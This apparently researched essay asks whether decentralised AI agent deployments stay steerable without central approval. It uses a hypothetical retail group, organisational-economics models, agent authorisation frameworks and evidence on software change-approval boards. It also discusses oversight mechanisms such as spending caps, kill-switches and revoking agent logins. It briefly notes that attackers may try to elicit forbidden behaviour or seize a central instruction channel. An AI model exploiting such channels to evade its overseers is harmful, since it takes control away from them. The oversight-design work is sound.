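# Bounded, Interoperable Autonomy: Can Decentralised AI Deployment Stay Steerable Without Central Approval?

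## What it means for decentralised AI deployment to be steerable

In decentralised AI deployment, many teams or organisations run AI agents on their own authority, without a central office approving each agent or action. The deployment is steerable if the people entitled to oversee the agents can still change what the agents do, or stop them. Companies, armies and governments have long faced a similar problem in deciding how much a branch manager or junior officer could do without asking. But AI agents act faster than a supervisor can read, and an organisation can run many copies of one design, so a flaw in that design appears in every copy at once. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study written at the Gradient Institute for the Australian government's industry department, give both features as reasons why practices for managing human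 staff cannot be applied to AI agents unchanged.

They define an AI agent as a large language model (the kind of system behind chatbots) together with software that runs it in a loop. The model plans a step towards its task, carries it out with the tools available, observes the result and repeats. The software, called the harness, turns the model's output into actions and can pause the agent at checkpoints until a person approves. The deployer is the person or organisation that puts the agent to work and is responsible for it.

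How freely an agent acts depends partly on its settings. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, treats autonomy as a design decision separate from capability and grades it by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. An approver steps in only when the agent is stuck or is about to do something consequential. An observer can only read the logs and press an emergency off-switch. A developer could build the same capable agent for any of these roles.

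### A retail group run three ways

Take a retail group with 40 teams. Each team runs one customer-service agent, which answers queries and pays refunds, and one purchasing agent, which orders stock. The group can organise these 80 agents in at least three ways.

Under central approval, an office at headquarters reviews every agent before launch and every later change to its instructions, and staff there approve each supplier order before it goes out. Headquarters sees nearly everything before it happens, but the approvals cause some delay.

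Under bounded autonomy, headquarters sets limits once and then lets teams act freely within them. A team may launch an agent or reword its instructions without asking. Its customer-service agent may refund up to £100, and its purchasing agent may spend up to £5,000 an order with suppliers on an agreed list. Anything larger goes to a person. Headquarters receives the logs and can withdraw any agent's login.

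If an organisation with 40 teams sets no limits on AI agents, each team gives its agents whatever access they seem to need, and headquarters has no list of the agents. If something goes wrong, someone has to call all 40 teams and hope that each knows how to switch its agents off.

Neither of the last two arrangements involves central approval, but they should be judged separately because headquarters gives up more control in one than in the other. Jensen and Meckling (1992), in *Specific and General Knowledge, and Organizational Structure*, define a decision right as "the right to decide on and to take an action". Fama and Jensen (1983), in *Separation of Ownership and Control*, divide a decision into four steps: initiating a proposal, ratifying it, implementing it and monitoring the result. Under central approval, a body outside the team ratifies proposals. Under bounded autonomy, headquarters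 ratifies a whole class of decisions in advance by setting the limit, and it keeps the monitoring. In the retail group with no limits, headquarters has given up both ratification and monitoring.

*AI-GRACE* (2026), a framework for authorising agents inside organisations, makes the same distinction. At its "Act with Approval" level, the agent can look things up and prepare its work freely, but a person must explicitly approve each consequential external action. At the "Bounded Autonomous" level, the agent carries out a defined class of consequential actions without individual approval and escalates when it reaches the limits of its mandate. Under *AI-GRACE*, the authorising body should also judge the agent's permitted actions in combination, including simultaneous actions and total exposure. If forty of the retailer's purchasing agents all order the same umbrella on a wet morning, they can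 commit the group to £200,000 even though each respects its £5,000 limit.

A boundary is a limit, set in advance, on what an agent may see, spend, change or contact without further permission. A spending cap is the obvious example. Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma (2026), in *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary*, use a wider notion that covers what people may delegate to the system, under what graduated authority, with what oversight, and how control returns to a person. They criticise current practice for burying these choices in prompts, tool definitions and runtime policies. If each of the retailer's teams has written its refund limit into its own agent's prompt, headquarters cannot read the 40 limits in one place, let alone change them.

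### What steering a fleet involves

Researchers use the word "steerability" for related but different things. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) applies it to a single agent working on a single task, and defines it as the agent's ability to expose and respond to human control signals during the task. The paper measures steerability as the average similarity between what the agent does after a user's message and a reference course of action that reflects the change the user intended. If a team leader told a purchasing agent to stop buying umbrellas, for example, this measure would compare the agent's next actions with a reference course in which it stops buying them.

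Headquarters has a larger problem, because it may have to redirect 40 purchasing agents whose conversations it has never seen. At that scale, steerability means that legitimate overseers can change or stop the behaviour of deployed agents. Its three measures are how long a correction takes, what it costs, and how many of the agents it reaches. An instruction that reaches 38 agents within a minute but never reaches the other two has not solved the problem. It also matters who can steer. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026) separates authorised steerability, which builders and users have, from unauthorised steerability, the ability of attackers to bring out forbidden behaviour. If headquarters can rewrite every agent's instructions through one channel, attackers have a reason to try to take control of that channel.

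An organisation can have approval without steerability, or the reverse. It may sign off every launch and still have no quick way to halt an agent afterwards. Reid and colleagues list the authority to stop an agent, pause a workflow, revoke tool access or roll back staged actions as a separate control, because reviewers without it "can approve but cannot meaningfully intervene". An organisation can also have an off-switch without requiring prior approval, as the observer role shows.

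Both instruments have limits. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) concludes that because agents can make thousands of decisions in an instant, people will often be unable to oversee them in real time and must set guardrails beforehand. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) adds that kill-switches and rollbacks may not help once an agent has done something irreversible, and that oversight costs money and reduces the autonomy that made the deployer want an agent. These are arguments for limits that hold without anyone watching, but they don't in themselves show that a central office should set those limits, since a payment system can enforce a £5,000 cap whether headquarters or the local team chose the figure.

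When agents come from different builders, steering them also depends on interoperability, which is the ability of separately built and run agents to identify, understand and work with one another through shared standards. For example, a message removing a supplier from the approved list has no effect on an agent that cannot parse it.

### Central in one respect, local in another

People may call a system "centralised" because of where decisions are made, where rules are written, or where information collects. These vary independently, but much of the argument over central control rests on the mistaken assumption that they vary together.

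The US government's policy on its own use of AI combines central rules with delegated decisions about risk. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), a memorandum from the White House budget office to the heads of federal agencies, sets minimum risk-management practices for "high-impact" AI across the executive branch, except in national security systems. An agency must stop using a system if it cannot properly mitigate the risk. But agency policies must allow agency heads to delegate the decision to accept a given risk to appropriate officials throughout the agency. Agencies report back to the centre through an inventory of their AI uses, which they update every year. The memorandum contains no results, so it does not show whether the arrangement works. An annual inventory may be useful for revising policy, but it comes far too late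 to correct an agent while it is misbehaving.

*Shared Understanding, Distributed Judgment* (Galey, 2026) describes how the Royal Air Force ran its fighters in the Battle of Britain. Radar stations and ground observers sent reports through filter rooms to build a common picture of incoming raids. The system's strength was how quickly it passed this picture around Fighter Command. Local sector stations decided when to scramble their fighters and where to send them, without waiting for direction from London. Galey, a US Air Force major, concludes that commanders should not confuse "the ability to observe with the obligation to decide". He is arguing for this approach and chose campaigns that went well, but the example still shows that shared information and local decisions can coexist under severe time pressure. AI agents might not use a shared picture as well as those officers, who understood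 what their commander wanted.

The retail group under bounded autonomy is a similar mixture. Headquarters sets the limits and collects the logs, while the teams and their agents make decisions within those limits. The group could change any one of these arrangements without changing the others. For example, each region could set its own refund cap while headquarters still collected every log.

### Who governs the other agent

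So far every agent has belonged to the retailer. Reid and colleagues sort deployments into three tiers by the minimum governance that any two interacting agents share.

| | Singular governance | Federated governance | Open environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who governs | One organisation governs every agent | Several organisations govern their own agents under agreed rules | No central authority governs the whole |
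| Basis of trust | The organisation knows where each agent came from | A shared framework or a mediator vouches for participants | Verification, or there is none |
| Who can apply controls | The deployer | The deployer and the shared framework | The deployer, plus whatever collective action achieves |
| Where new risks arise | Interactions among the deployer's own agents | Other parties' diverging interests and hidden designs | Unknown counterparties and the behaviour of whole populations |
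| In the retail group | A purchasing agent sends a request to the group's own warehouse agent | A purchasing agent bargains with a supplier's agent under a standing contract | A customer's personal agent turns up on the website and asks for a refund |

The deployer's control shrinks from left to right. Inside its own system, the retailer can halt both sides of an exchange. Once its purchasing agent has made a deal with a supplier's agent, the retailer can halt only its own side and cannot cancel the commitment alone. It must rely on the supplier's cooperation, the contract's dispute procedure or the courts, all of which move at human speed. In an open environment, there may be no contract to invoke. A deployer can then limit what its agent is able to do, or let it deal more widely and depend on voluntary standards and public infrastructure. Reid and colleagues report that much of this is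 still immature.

The tiers do not match company boundaries exactly. Reid and colleagues allow that an "organisation" can be a division or even a team, so the 40 teams may form a federation if headquarters has no power to act across all of them. They also hold that a deployer enters a tier by its own decision, not because its agents become more capable. Yet they warn that a service built for human customers leaves the singular tier as soon as a customer sends an agent instead. The retailer chose to open a public website, but it did not choose to deal with a customer's agent and may not notice when it does.

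### What organisations had deployed by mid-2026

The retail group is somewhat ahead of common practice. Reid and colleagues consulted people from online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and agent start-ups, and found two dominant patterns in mid-2026. One was the internal productivity agent, such as a coding, research or scheduling assistant, whose output a person can review or, for code, a program can check. The other was the customer-facing agent with strict guardrails and a narrow job, such as turning submitted documents into structured data or answering queries from a standard handbook. When such systems had several components, one usually handed the whole case to the next, and often only one agent was active at a time.

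Deliberate links between agents were rare. Coding tools started helper agents to work on parts of a task in parallel, and productivity agents belonging to different employees could interact by accident through a shared calendar or document. But the consultations turned up no organisation that had deliberately connected agents across several business functions through explicit protocols. The closest example to the retailer's purchasing agents was Pactum's system, which negotiated with Walmart's suppliers within set parameters, while people still negotiated for the suppliers.

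This evidence is qualitative and gives no counts, and it comes from a selection of firms in a market that was changing quickly. It fits a pattern of organisations cautiously putting agents into use by giving them little autonomy. Consumers were less careful, and could install a broad-purpose agent such as OpenClaw without asking a risk department. In January 2026, Mastercard launched a service in Australia that let cardholders authorise an agent to complete purchases. Outside agents may therefore reach the retailer's website before the retailer's own teams have connected their agents to one another.

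### A question that evidence can answer

"Is decentralised deployment steerable?" is too loose to test. A small calculation, with invented figures, shows what a better question has to include. Suppose a badly worded change reaches all 40 customer-service agents, each of which pays 30 refunds a day, spread evenly over day and night, and now overpays by £20 a time. Every payment stays under the £100 limit. The loss is

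agents affected × refunds per agent per day × overpayment × days until correction,

or £24,000 for each day the error lasts. If staff notice after two days and a fix reaches every agent within an hour, the group loses about £49,000. If the fix must itself wait five days for central approval, the loss is £168,000.

Central approval might have caught the bad change before launch. On these figures, if staff would notice the error equally soon either way, the approval office would have to catch about 71 per cent of such changes to offset the delay it adds to corrections. If headquarters lets urgent fixes skip the queue, the office adds no such delay, and every bad change it catches is a net benefit. Removing it would then leave the group worse off on this count unless something else made up for the missed errors, such as better testing by the teams, a lower cap or quicker detection.

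Correcting a mistake quickly hardly helps with a binding £5,000 order, because the harm is done once the supplier accepts. Only a check or limit applied before then can help, and the size of the limit determines how much harm one mistake can do.

Decisions will differ, even when the same agent makes them, in whether an organisation can remove prior approval without taking longer to correct errors or allowing more harm before it corrects them.

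## The economics of central and local decisions

The economic argument for leaving decisions to local people is mainly about knowledge. Hayek (1945) made it in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, against economists who thought a central board could plan a whole economy. He accepted that such a board might gather the best scientific experts, but argued that it could not gather "the knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place", such as which machine is idle or which cargo ship is about to sail half empty. Many people each hold a little of this knowledge, and it goes out of date quickly.

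Hayek did not think better reporting would solve the problem. Statisticians have to lump together items that differ in location or quality, and the right decision may depend on those differences. The retail group's weekly figures might list 300 umbrellas at one branch without recording that most of them are for children. Planners would therefore have to leave such decisions to the "man on the spot", or at least make them with his active cooperation. The second option would allow a central office to decide after consulting local staff.

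Local knowledge isn't enough either. A shop manager also needs to know how her choices fit with everyone else's, and in a market she can learn much of this from prices. When a source of tin runs out, the price rises, and manufacturers use less tin without having to know why the supply fell. The retailer's purchasing agents can respond to suppliers' prices in the same way. But a branch can't learn from market prices that its discount is taking customers from another branch. The branches have to find that out by talking to one another, or headquarters has to set the discounts.

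### Two divisions that have to fit together

Alonso, Dessein and Matouschek (2008), in *When Does Coordination Require Centralization?*, compare these two solutions in a mathematical model. An organisation has two divisions, and each needs one decision, which the model treats as a number. Local conditions determine the ideal value of that number, and only the division's own manager knows it. A division loses money when its decision misses the ideal, and also when the two divisions' decisions differ. For the first division,

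loss = (d₁ − θ₁)² + δ(d₁ − d₂)²

where d₁ and d₂ are the two decisions, θ₁ is the first division's ideal and δ is the weight on mismatch. The second division's loss has the same form. A multinational that sells one product in two regions has this kind of problem, because a shared design is cheaper to make but customers in each region would prefer their own.

Suppose the ideals are 1 and −1 and the mismatch weight is 1. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose everyone knows both ideals, except the uninformed headquarters in the third row of the table.

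| Who decides | Decisions | Loss from poor local fit | Loss from mismatch | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informed headquarters, minimising the joint loss | 0.2 and −0.2 | 1.28 | 0.32 | 1.60 |
| Informed divisions, each minimising its own loss | 1/3 and −1/3 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 1.78 |
| Headquarters that knows neither ideal | 0 and 0 | 2.00 | 0 | 2.00 |
| Divisions that ignore mismatch altogether | 1 and −1 | 0 | 8.00 | 8.00 |

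A self-interested division chooses the point halfway between its own ideal and the other division's decision, so the two settle at 1/3 and −1/3. Headquarters pulls the decisions closer together because it counts the loss from mismatch to both divisions. An informed and impartial headquarters can never do worse than the divisions, since it could always copy their choices. So in this model local control can do better only if headquarters lacks some information, and here that lack does more harm than the divisions' self-interest.

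The example leaves out strategic communication, the main subject of the paper. In the full model, managers report their ideals but cannot prove them, so they can exaggerate. Suppose the first manager's ideal is 1 and she reports to headquarters. She expects headquarters to pull her decision towards the other division's, so she claims an ideal above 1 to offset the compromise. Headquarters knows she has a reason to exaggerate and discounts what she says, so it learns only a range in which her ideal lies. The ranges are wider for more extreme ideals. If coordination becomes more important, headquarters compromises more, which gives her more reason to exaggerate, and headquarters learns less.

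Now suppose headquarters does not decide, and she talks to the other manager instead. She still exaggerates, because she wants him to move further towards her. But if coordination becomes more important, he is more willing to move anyway, since a mismatch hurts his division too. She then has less reason to exaggerate, and he learns more from what she says.

Managers still tell headquarters more of the truth than they tell each other, but the gap narrows as the weight on mismatch grows. For managers who care only about their own division, the paper's formulas give the share of uncertainty about each ideal that remains after everyone has reported. With a mismatch weight of 1, this share is 10 per cent at headquarters and 18 per cent between managers. With a weight of 4, it is 13 and 16 per cent. Both figures approach one-seventh, or about 14 per cent, as the weight grows without limit.

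Which structure performs better depends on the mismatch weight and on how biased managers are towards their own divisions. Alonso and colleagues write this bias as λ, the weight a manager puts on her own division's profit, with 1 − λ on the other's. An impartial manager has a λ of 1/2 and a completely selfish one has a λ of 1. If there is some bias but λ is below 17/28, decentralisation performs better however high the mismatch weight is, except in the limit, where the two structures tie. At 17/28, a manager weighs her own division about one and a half times as heavily as the other. Decentralisation also performs better at any level of bias if the mismatch weight is low enough. Centralisation performs better only when the bias and the mismatch weight are both high enough.

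The difference can be small, though. With a mismatch weight of 1 and wholly selfish managers, the expected loss is 0.46 when headquarters decides and 0.50 when the divisions decide, in units of the total variance of the two ideals. If λ is 0.6, the loss is slightly lower when the divisions decide, but both losses are about 0.42, so an organisation in that position would gain very little from changing its structure.

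It might gain more by making its managers less biased. Before 1918, General Motors paid division managers a share of their own division's profits. It later introduced a bonus plan that also rewarded them for the company's results, and set up committees where they exchanged information. Alfred Sloan, its long-time president, thought the bonus plan had done almost as much as the company's system of coordination to make decentralisation work. BP made similar changes after splitting its exploration business into almost 50 semi-autonomous units in the early 1990s. Alonso and colleagues offered these cases as informal evidence and knew of no statistical test of their predictions.

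They also find that the case for centralisation is stronger when one division decides first, because the first manager can stick closely to her own ideal, knowing that the second will have to adjust. In this case, for any given bias, centralisation does better once coordination is important enough, although decentralisation still does better if the bias is small enough. This variant may be closer to how AI agents work, since one agent often acts on what another has already done. If a customer-service agent promises delivery by Friday, the warehouse agent has to plan around that promise.

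An AI agent's instructions can bias it much as a career or bonus can bias a person. If a team tells its purchasing agent to keep that team's own shelves full, the agent may overstate how much scarce stock the shop needs. Headquarters could have every team add the group's total sales to its agent's objective. This would probably be quicker than redesigning a bonus plan, but headquarters would still have to check that the agents behaved accordingly. The model also leaves out rules such as the £5,000 order cap, because it lets the organisation choose only who decides. A separate theory of optimal limits covers such rules.

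### How AI might favour the centre

Hayek's argument is weaker if a computer system can collect what the man on the spot knows. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that "transformative" AI, able to do all the cognitive work people do, would make this possible. It would turn local knowledge into records and models that a firm can copy and move, and let headquarters process far more of that knowledge at once.

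Their model comes from the property-rights theory of the firm. No contract can cover every situation, and the owner of an asset decides how to use it in the situations left out. In a café chain with a headquarters and two local managers, a manager can put effort into learning what her neighbourhood likes to eat, but no contract can specify that effort. She and headquarters bargain over the proceeds afterwards. Owning her café would let her earn something even if the bargaining failed, so she would have a stronger reason to make the effort.

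The comparison depends on two quantities. The first is a coordination multiplier, the factor by which a manager's effort becomes more productive when headquarters directs both cafés together. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig call it λ, but it is unrelated to the λ in Alonso and colleagues' model, which measures managerial bias. The closest parameter in that model is δ. The second quantity is local autonomy, α, the share of her effort's value that the manager could obtain without headquarters.

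Let v be the value of a little more effort when the manager works with headquarters and they have only her café. The bargaining rule pays each party its average contribution over all the orders in which the parties could join. If headquarters owns both cafés, the part of the manager's reward that depends on ownership is λv/6. If she owns her own café, that part is v/6 + αv/2. Multiplying both by six and dividing by v shows that central ownership gives her the stronger incentive when

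λ > 1 + 3α.

Headquarters' incentive to invest is always at least as strong when it owns the cafés as when it doesn't. So when the inequality holds, central ownership strengthens everyone's incentives and produces a higher total surplus. If a manager could obtain half the value alone, α is 0.5 and the multiplier must exceed 2.5. If she could obtain nothing alone, any gain from coordination is enough. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, because central ownership can still produce a higher surplus below the threshold if headquarters' own effort is valuable enough.

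The result reverses if a manager cannot hand over her knowledge and her café is worthless without it. When headquarters bargains with one manager, it then gains nothing from owning the other's café, because it lacks the knowledge to run that café. Central ownership therefore adds nothing to headquarters' incentives, but it removes each manager's fallback and weakens her incentive to make an effort. Local ownership gives the higher surplus, however large the coordination multiplier would otherwise be. This is Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's formal version of Hayek's argument, and they expect AI to make it apply less often.

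Their second channel is processing capacity. Suppose there are N identical units and headquarters can handle only K of them. The sufficient condition becomes

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

With 40 shops and an α of 0.5, the multiplier must exceed about 6.1 if headquarters can handle ten shops. If AI allows headquarters to handle all 40, the threshold falls to about 1.5.

This supports a central AI system that makes decisions, which is different from a central office where people approve them. If headquarters staff still have to read every request, K is the number they can read, however fast the computers are. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's incentive argument also applies more to people than to agents. An agent does not need a fallback income to learn what customers like, but the employees who write and improve its instructions may well put in less effort if headquarters can take over the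 result.

The two models differ most over what makes knowledge hard to move. For Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, the obstacle is mainly technical. Alonso and colleagues show that managers distort what they report even when communication takes no effort. AI would avoid that problem where headquarters can read till records directly, since the manager has little chance to exaggerate them. It would help less with a manager's forecast of next month's demand or a report written by her agent.

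People may also have good reason to keep their knowledge to themselves. Brynjolfsson and Benzell (2018), in *The Centralization of Information and Authority in the Digital Economy*, give an example of a wholesaler and a retailer. When only the retailer understands local demand, the two split a surplus of 3/16 equally. Once the wholesaler can obtain that knowledge with sensors and software, the total surplus rises to 1/4, but the retailer's share falls from 3/32 to zero. A retailer who expected this might refuse the sensors, but a firm's branch manager probably couldn't.

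An older objection is that planners need prices as well as computing power. Cosmos Institute's *AI won’t fix central planning* describes Victor Glushkov's 1962 proposal to the Soviet authorities for a nationwide computer network to allocate resources without market prices. The objection is strongest for a whole economy. A retailer that centralises its ordering still buys and sells at market prices, so its headquarters has information that a Soviet planner lacked.

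Brynjolfsson and Hitzig name several conditions that still favour local decisions. Some knowledge is hard to record, such as what an experienced employee hears in a customer's voice, and AI systems can fail on rare cases with little past data. Signals take time to travel, so a rover on Mars has to act without waiting for instructions from Earth. Even contracts between machines will leave gaps, and an agent may need some authority to act when something unforeseen happens. Laws may require a human decision-maker, and people may want one, for example to pass sentence in court. Local decisions may also do better in turbulent periods, which fits Hayek's view that economic problems arise only because things change. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect such cases to make up a shrinking share of the economy as AI improves, though perhaps not steadily.

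### Knowledge can also move outward

In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a comment on Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's chapter, Goldfarb accepts that AI could centralise power but argues that it could equally decentralise it. He points out that in many franchises, headquarters holds the knowledge about marketing and supply chains that is hard to write down, while the local routines are already in a manual. If AI makes headquarters' knowledge available to everyone, a restaurant owner can forecast demand and manage stock without a franchisor. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig allow for this in their chapter, but still expect the centre to have the advantage where the units depend heavily on one another.

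Goldfarb's other arguments concern who gets to use AI. He argues that one person with AI may be able to do work that used to take a department, and cites an experiment in which individuals with AI matched teams without it on an innovation task. He also expects AI to spread widely if it follows the pattern of personal computers and mobile phones. By late 2024, 40 per cent of US adults aged 18 to 64 used generative AI. Continued wide access would depend partly on competition between AI developers and on whether regulators permit open models.

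Goldfarb's example of online shops shows how coordination and local decisions can be combined. Amazon's marketplace and Shopify provide logistics, payments and analytics, while millions of small sellers decide what to offer. But the sellers depend on the platforms for those services. Goldfarb also warns that decentralisation has risks, because wider access to AI could make cyberattacks and misinformation campaigns easier.

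Part of the disagreement arises because "centralisation" can describe decisions within a firm or across the economy. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig treat Sam Altman's prediction of a billion-dollar company with one employee as a sign of centralisation, while Goldfarb replies that it could equally be radical decentralisation. One person would make every decision inside such a company, but if thousands of these companies replaced a few large ones, decisions across the economy would be less concentrated. For the retail group, the relevant question is who decides inside the firm, so evidence about the number or size of firms is only indirectly relevant.

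### Whether AI has centralised firms

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's early evidence includes two clear cases of headquarters taking decisions away from shops. In the 1980s, the headquarters of the cookie chain Mrs. Fields used an expert system to tell each shop when to mix dough, call in extra staff or hand out free samples. Walmart began linking its stores to headquarters by satellite in 1987, and central managers chose what each store would stock. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also report that the four largest US retailers' share of sales rose from less than 15 per cent in the 1970s to over 40 per cent. This is weaker evidence of centralisation, because a large retailer can still let its branches decide. Most of these changes happened before generative AI, and Brynjolfsson and Hitzig leave it to future research to test whether firms that adopt AI centralise authority.

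The largest direct test of a related technology is consistent with Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's argument. *Predictive analytics and centralization of authority* (Labro, Lang and Omartian, 2023) used census data from 2010 and 2015 on more than 25,000 US manufacturing plants. Plants that made more use of predictive analytics, software that forecasts future outcomes from past data, delegated less to their managers. According to the Kenan Institute's summary, *Increased Use of Predictive Analytics Is Re-Shaping the Factory Floor*, headquarters took more control over hiring, pay, pricing, advertising and capital spending. It could forecast demand and staffing needs while relying less on what the plant manager knew, which is close to Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's first channel. However, the study reports an association, and some firms may have bought the software because they already wanted more central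 control.

Lehmann (2026), in *HR analytics*, found the opposite in Swiss organisations. Those that used analytics to manage staff gave lower levels more authority over operational and strategic decisions. Lehmann adjusted for observed differences between users and non-users, but unobserved differences could still explain the result. He had thought the effect could go either way, because analytics can favour the centre by reducing the advantage of local knowledge. It can also give local staff more information and let their superiors see more easily what they do, which makes delegation less risky.

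These two findings could both be right. In Fama and Jensen's terms, headquarters can use better information to ratify decisions itself, or to monitor decisions that it leaves to others. If software shows a retailer's managers every refund within minutes, they could choose to approve refunds centrally, or to raise the local limit because they would notice misuse sooner. The studies also differ in country, industry and type of software, so comparing them can't show which difference matters.

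An older US Census Bureau working paper by McElheran helps to explain why firms might choose differently. It covers authority over information-technology purchases in firms with several sites. Sites tended to have more discretion if they had an information advantage or contributed a relatively large part of the firm's sales. Firms tended to centralise where their sites' operations depended on one another, or where the sites were similar. The correlations with information advantage and interdependence match the trade-off in Alonso and colleagues' model. The correlation with similarity suggests that 40 near-identical shops may be easier to run centrally than 40 very different ones.

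Research on generative AI is newer and mostly measures other things. Kim and Koning (2026), in *AI-Native Firms*, compared US start-ups built around AI with others in the same industry and cohort. The AI-native firms were 25 per cent smaller, their share of managers was roughly 15 per cent lower, and their hierarchies were half a seniority level flatter. A flatter firm may give its staff more freedom, or its founders may make more of the decisions themselves, and job titles don't show which. The Next Web's *AI-native startups hire fewer juniors and more elites, Harvard study finds* stresses the same research's finding that these firms hire mainly senior people from elite universities. That would limit how widely the new opportunities spread.

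The evidence on the number of new firms supports Goldfarb. Bena, Bian and Giannetti (2026), in *Prompted to Start*, found 20 per cent more start-up formation in industries more exposed to generative AI than in less exposed ones. The growth extended to regions with little venture capital. Inside existing firms, access is widespread but use is often limited. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026), in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, found workers using AI in 23 per cent of firms, or 41 per cent when weighted by employment, but 65 per cent used it for three or fewer tasks. Workers sometimes used AI although their firm had not adopted it. In those cases, AI use has spread without headquarters deciding to delegate, and headquarters may not know there is anything to oversee.

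These studies show that firms have used better information both to centralise and to delegate decisions, which is a reason to doubt that AI pushes all firms in the same direction. However, none of the studies measures what happens to decision rights when a firm deploys agents that act on their own, and none assigns authority at random, as field experiments on delegation can.

### Reversing a decision

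Both formal models concern who should make a decision, and neither covers what happens when someone needs to undo it. Alonso and colleagues assume that the organisation cannot reassign a decision right before its holder has used it, and their model ends once the decisions are made. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig model how people invest, produce and divide the proceeds. They mention that a headquarters can withhold access to the whole network from a manager who breaks a contract, which is similar to withdrawing an agent's login. But they treat this as a way to enforce contracts and don't model how quickly it works.

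People in these models can be selfish or badly informed, but they never carry out a decision they didn't intend. Extending the earlier example shows how large the loss from an unintended decision can be. Suppose the divisions make their decisions daily, and a badly worded instruction makes the first division's agent choose 3 instead of 1/3. If the second division stays at −1/3, the total loss rises from 1.78 to 26.67 a day. Handing the decisions to a fully informed headquarters would have saved only 0.18 a day, so one day of the error adds as much loss as headquarters would have prevented in 140 days. Headquarters could make the same kind of mistake, and might send it to both divisions at once. In either case, as with the overpaid refunds, the loss grows until someone reverses the decision.

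## Central approval: what it catches and what it costs

An approval office can stop a badly worded instruction before any agent acts on it, so nobody has to reverse it afterwards. But good instructions also have to wait for review, and so do corrections unless they can skip the queue. Whether the office is worth having depends on how many mistakes its reviewers catch and how long they take.

### How an approval gate works

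Suppose a team at the retail group wants to reword its customer-service agent's refund instructions. The team sends headquarters the new wording, the reason for it and some test results, and the request joins a queue. When a reviewer reaches it, she reads the wording and may test it on old customer messages. She then approves it, rejects it or sends it back with questions. Headquarters records her decision, and the agent's software will not load new instructions without a recorded approval. Without this check, a team in a hurry could skip the review.

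Central approval may prevent mistakes even if the reviewer never rejects anything, because the team may correct wording it expects her to question or drop a proposal it would struggle to defend. It also leaves a record, so investigators can find out later who approved what. Regulators commonly require someone other than the author to approve a change. DORA, a research programme on how organisations build and release software, notes that a colleague's review can meet this requirement, so the requirement alone doesn't make a central office necessary.

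### Why a busy office is slow

If requests arrive at random, a standard formula from queueing theory gives the average time from request to verdict:

mean time = 1 / (capacity − arrivals)

Capacity is the number of requests the office could review in a week if it never ran out of work. Arrivals are the requests it receives in an average week. The table assumes a capacity of 50. Its last column shows the money lost to the invented refund error, which costs £24,000 a day, while a fix waits in the queue.

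| Requests a week | Mean time to a verdict | Average number of requests in the office | Loss while the fix waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.1 week | 4 | £16,800 |
| 48 | 0.5 week | 24 | £84,000 |
| 49.5 | 2 weeks | 99 | £336,000 |

The time rises so steeply because the office needs spare capacity to recover from busy weeks. Suppose ten extra requests arrive in one week. An office that normally receives 40 requests a week can do ten extra reviews a week, so it clears the backlog in about a week. An office that normally receives 48 can do only two extra, so it needs about five weeks, and another busy week may come before it has finished. Quiet weeks don't make up for this, because reviewers can't work ahead on requests that haven't arrived.

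The formula assumes that arrivals and review times both vary at random, and that the office works like a single reviewer who takes requests in order. It gives a long-run average, and a queue very close to capacity can take years to settle to that average, so the two-week figure is not a forecast for any particular month. If every review took the same time, requests would wait half as long before their review began. If all 40 teams sent in changes on the day a new model came out, requests would wait longer.

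Small reductions in demand can greatly reduce delays. If 48 requests arrive each week, exempting one in six reduces arrivals to 40 and cuts the average time by four-fifths. Reviewing eight more requests a week would have the same effect, but the existing staff might have to read less carefully to do it.

### Change boards in software

Many companies already require central approval for changes to their computer systems. In the classic process, a team files a request and then appears before a change advisory board, which may meet only every two weeks.

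Nicole Forsgren, Jez Humble and Gene Kim reported DORA's findings on these boards in their 2018 book *Accelerate*, based on surveys from 2014 to 2017. Organisations that required approval from a board or manager outside the team released software less often, took longer to deliver each change and took longer to restore service after a failure. The slower recovery matters for steerability because restoring service is a kind of correction. The share of changes that failed was no lower. Forsgren, Humble and Kim call external approval "worse than having no change approval process at all", in a passage that Johnston (2021) quotes in *What the FCA found when analyzing 1 million production changes*.

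DORA's 2019 report also found slower delivery and no sign of fewer failures. DORA's explanation is that slow approval leads teams to release larger batches of changes less often, and larger batches are more likely to cause problems. DORA warns that organisations often respond to failures by adding more approvals, which makes the batches larger still.

That warning is also a reason to doubt the strongest conclusion in *Accelerate*, whose findings are correlations between survey answers. If organisations add approvals after failures, approval boards will be more common where systems were already fragile, and will look less useful than they are.

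The research examined who should approve changes, if anyone. It did not test whether an organisation needs change management, which also includes coordinating changes and keeping records. Forrester's *The New Change Management* makes this distinction in defence of change management, and the research firm's own findings fit it. One of the strongest correlations in the research was between effective change management and higher availability, meaning that systems were running more of the time. But sending every change to a board had no correlation with availability, business results or the share of changes that failed. The evidence therefore counts against sending every change to a distant board, but not against having a second person check changes.

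The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates UK financial firms, studied more than a million changes that firms made to live systems in 2019. Its report, *Implementing Technology Change* (2021), drew on firms' operational records as well as questionnaires, and its main sample was 23 firms. Firms' review boards approved over 90 per cent of the major changes they considered, and some rejected none all year. Firms recorded 3.8 incidents per 100 major changes, compared with 1.6 per 100 changes of all types. The FCA questioned whether the boards were an effective check, and suggested that many acted more like flight control.

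Firms send boards the riskiest changes, so the higher incident rate does not show that boards fail. People at the FCA's workshops blamed the complexity of major changes, which teams often can't break into smaller parts.

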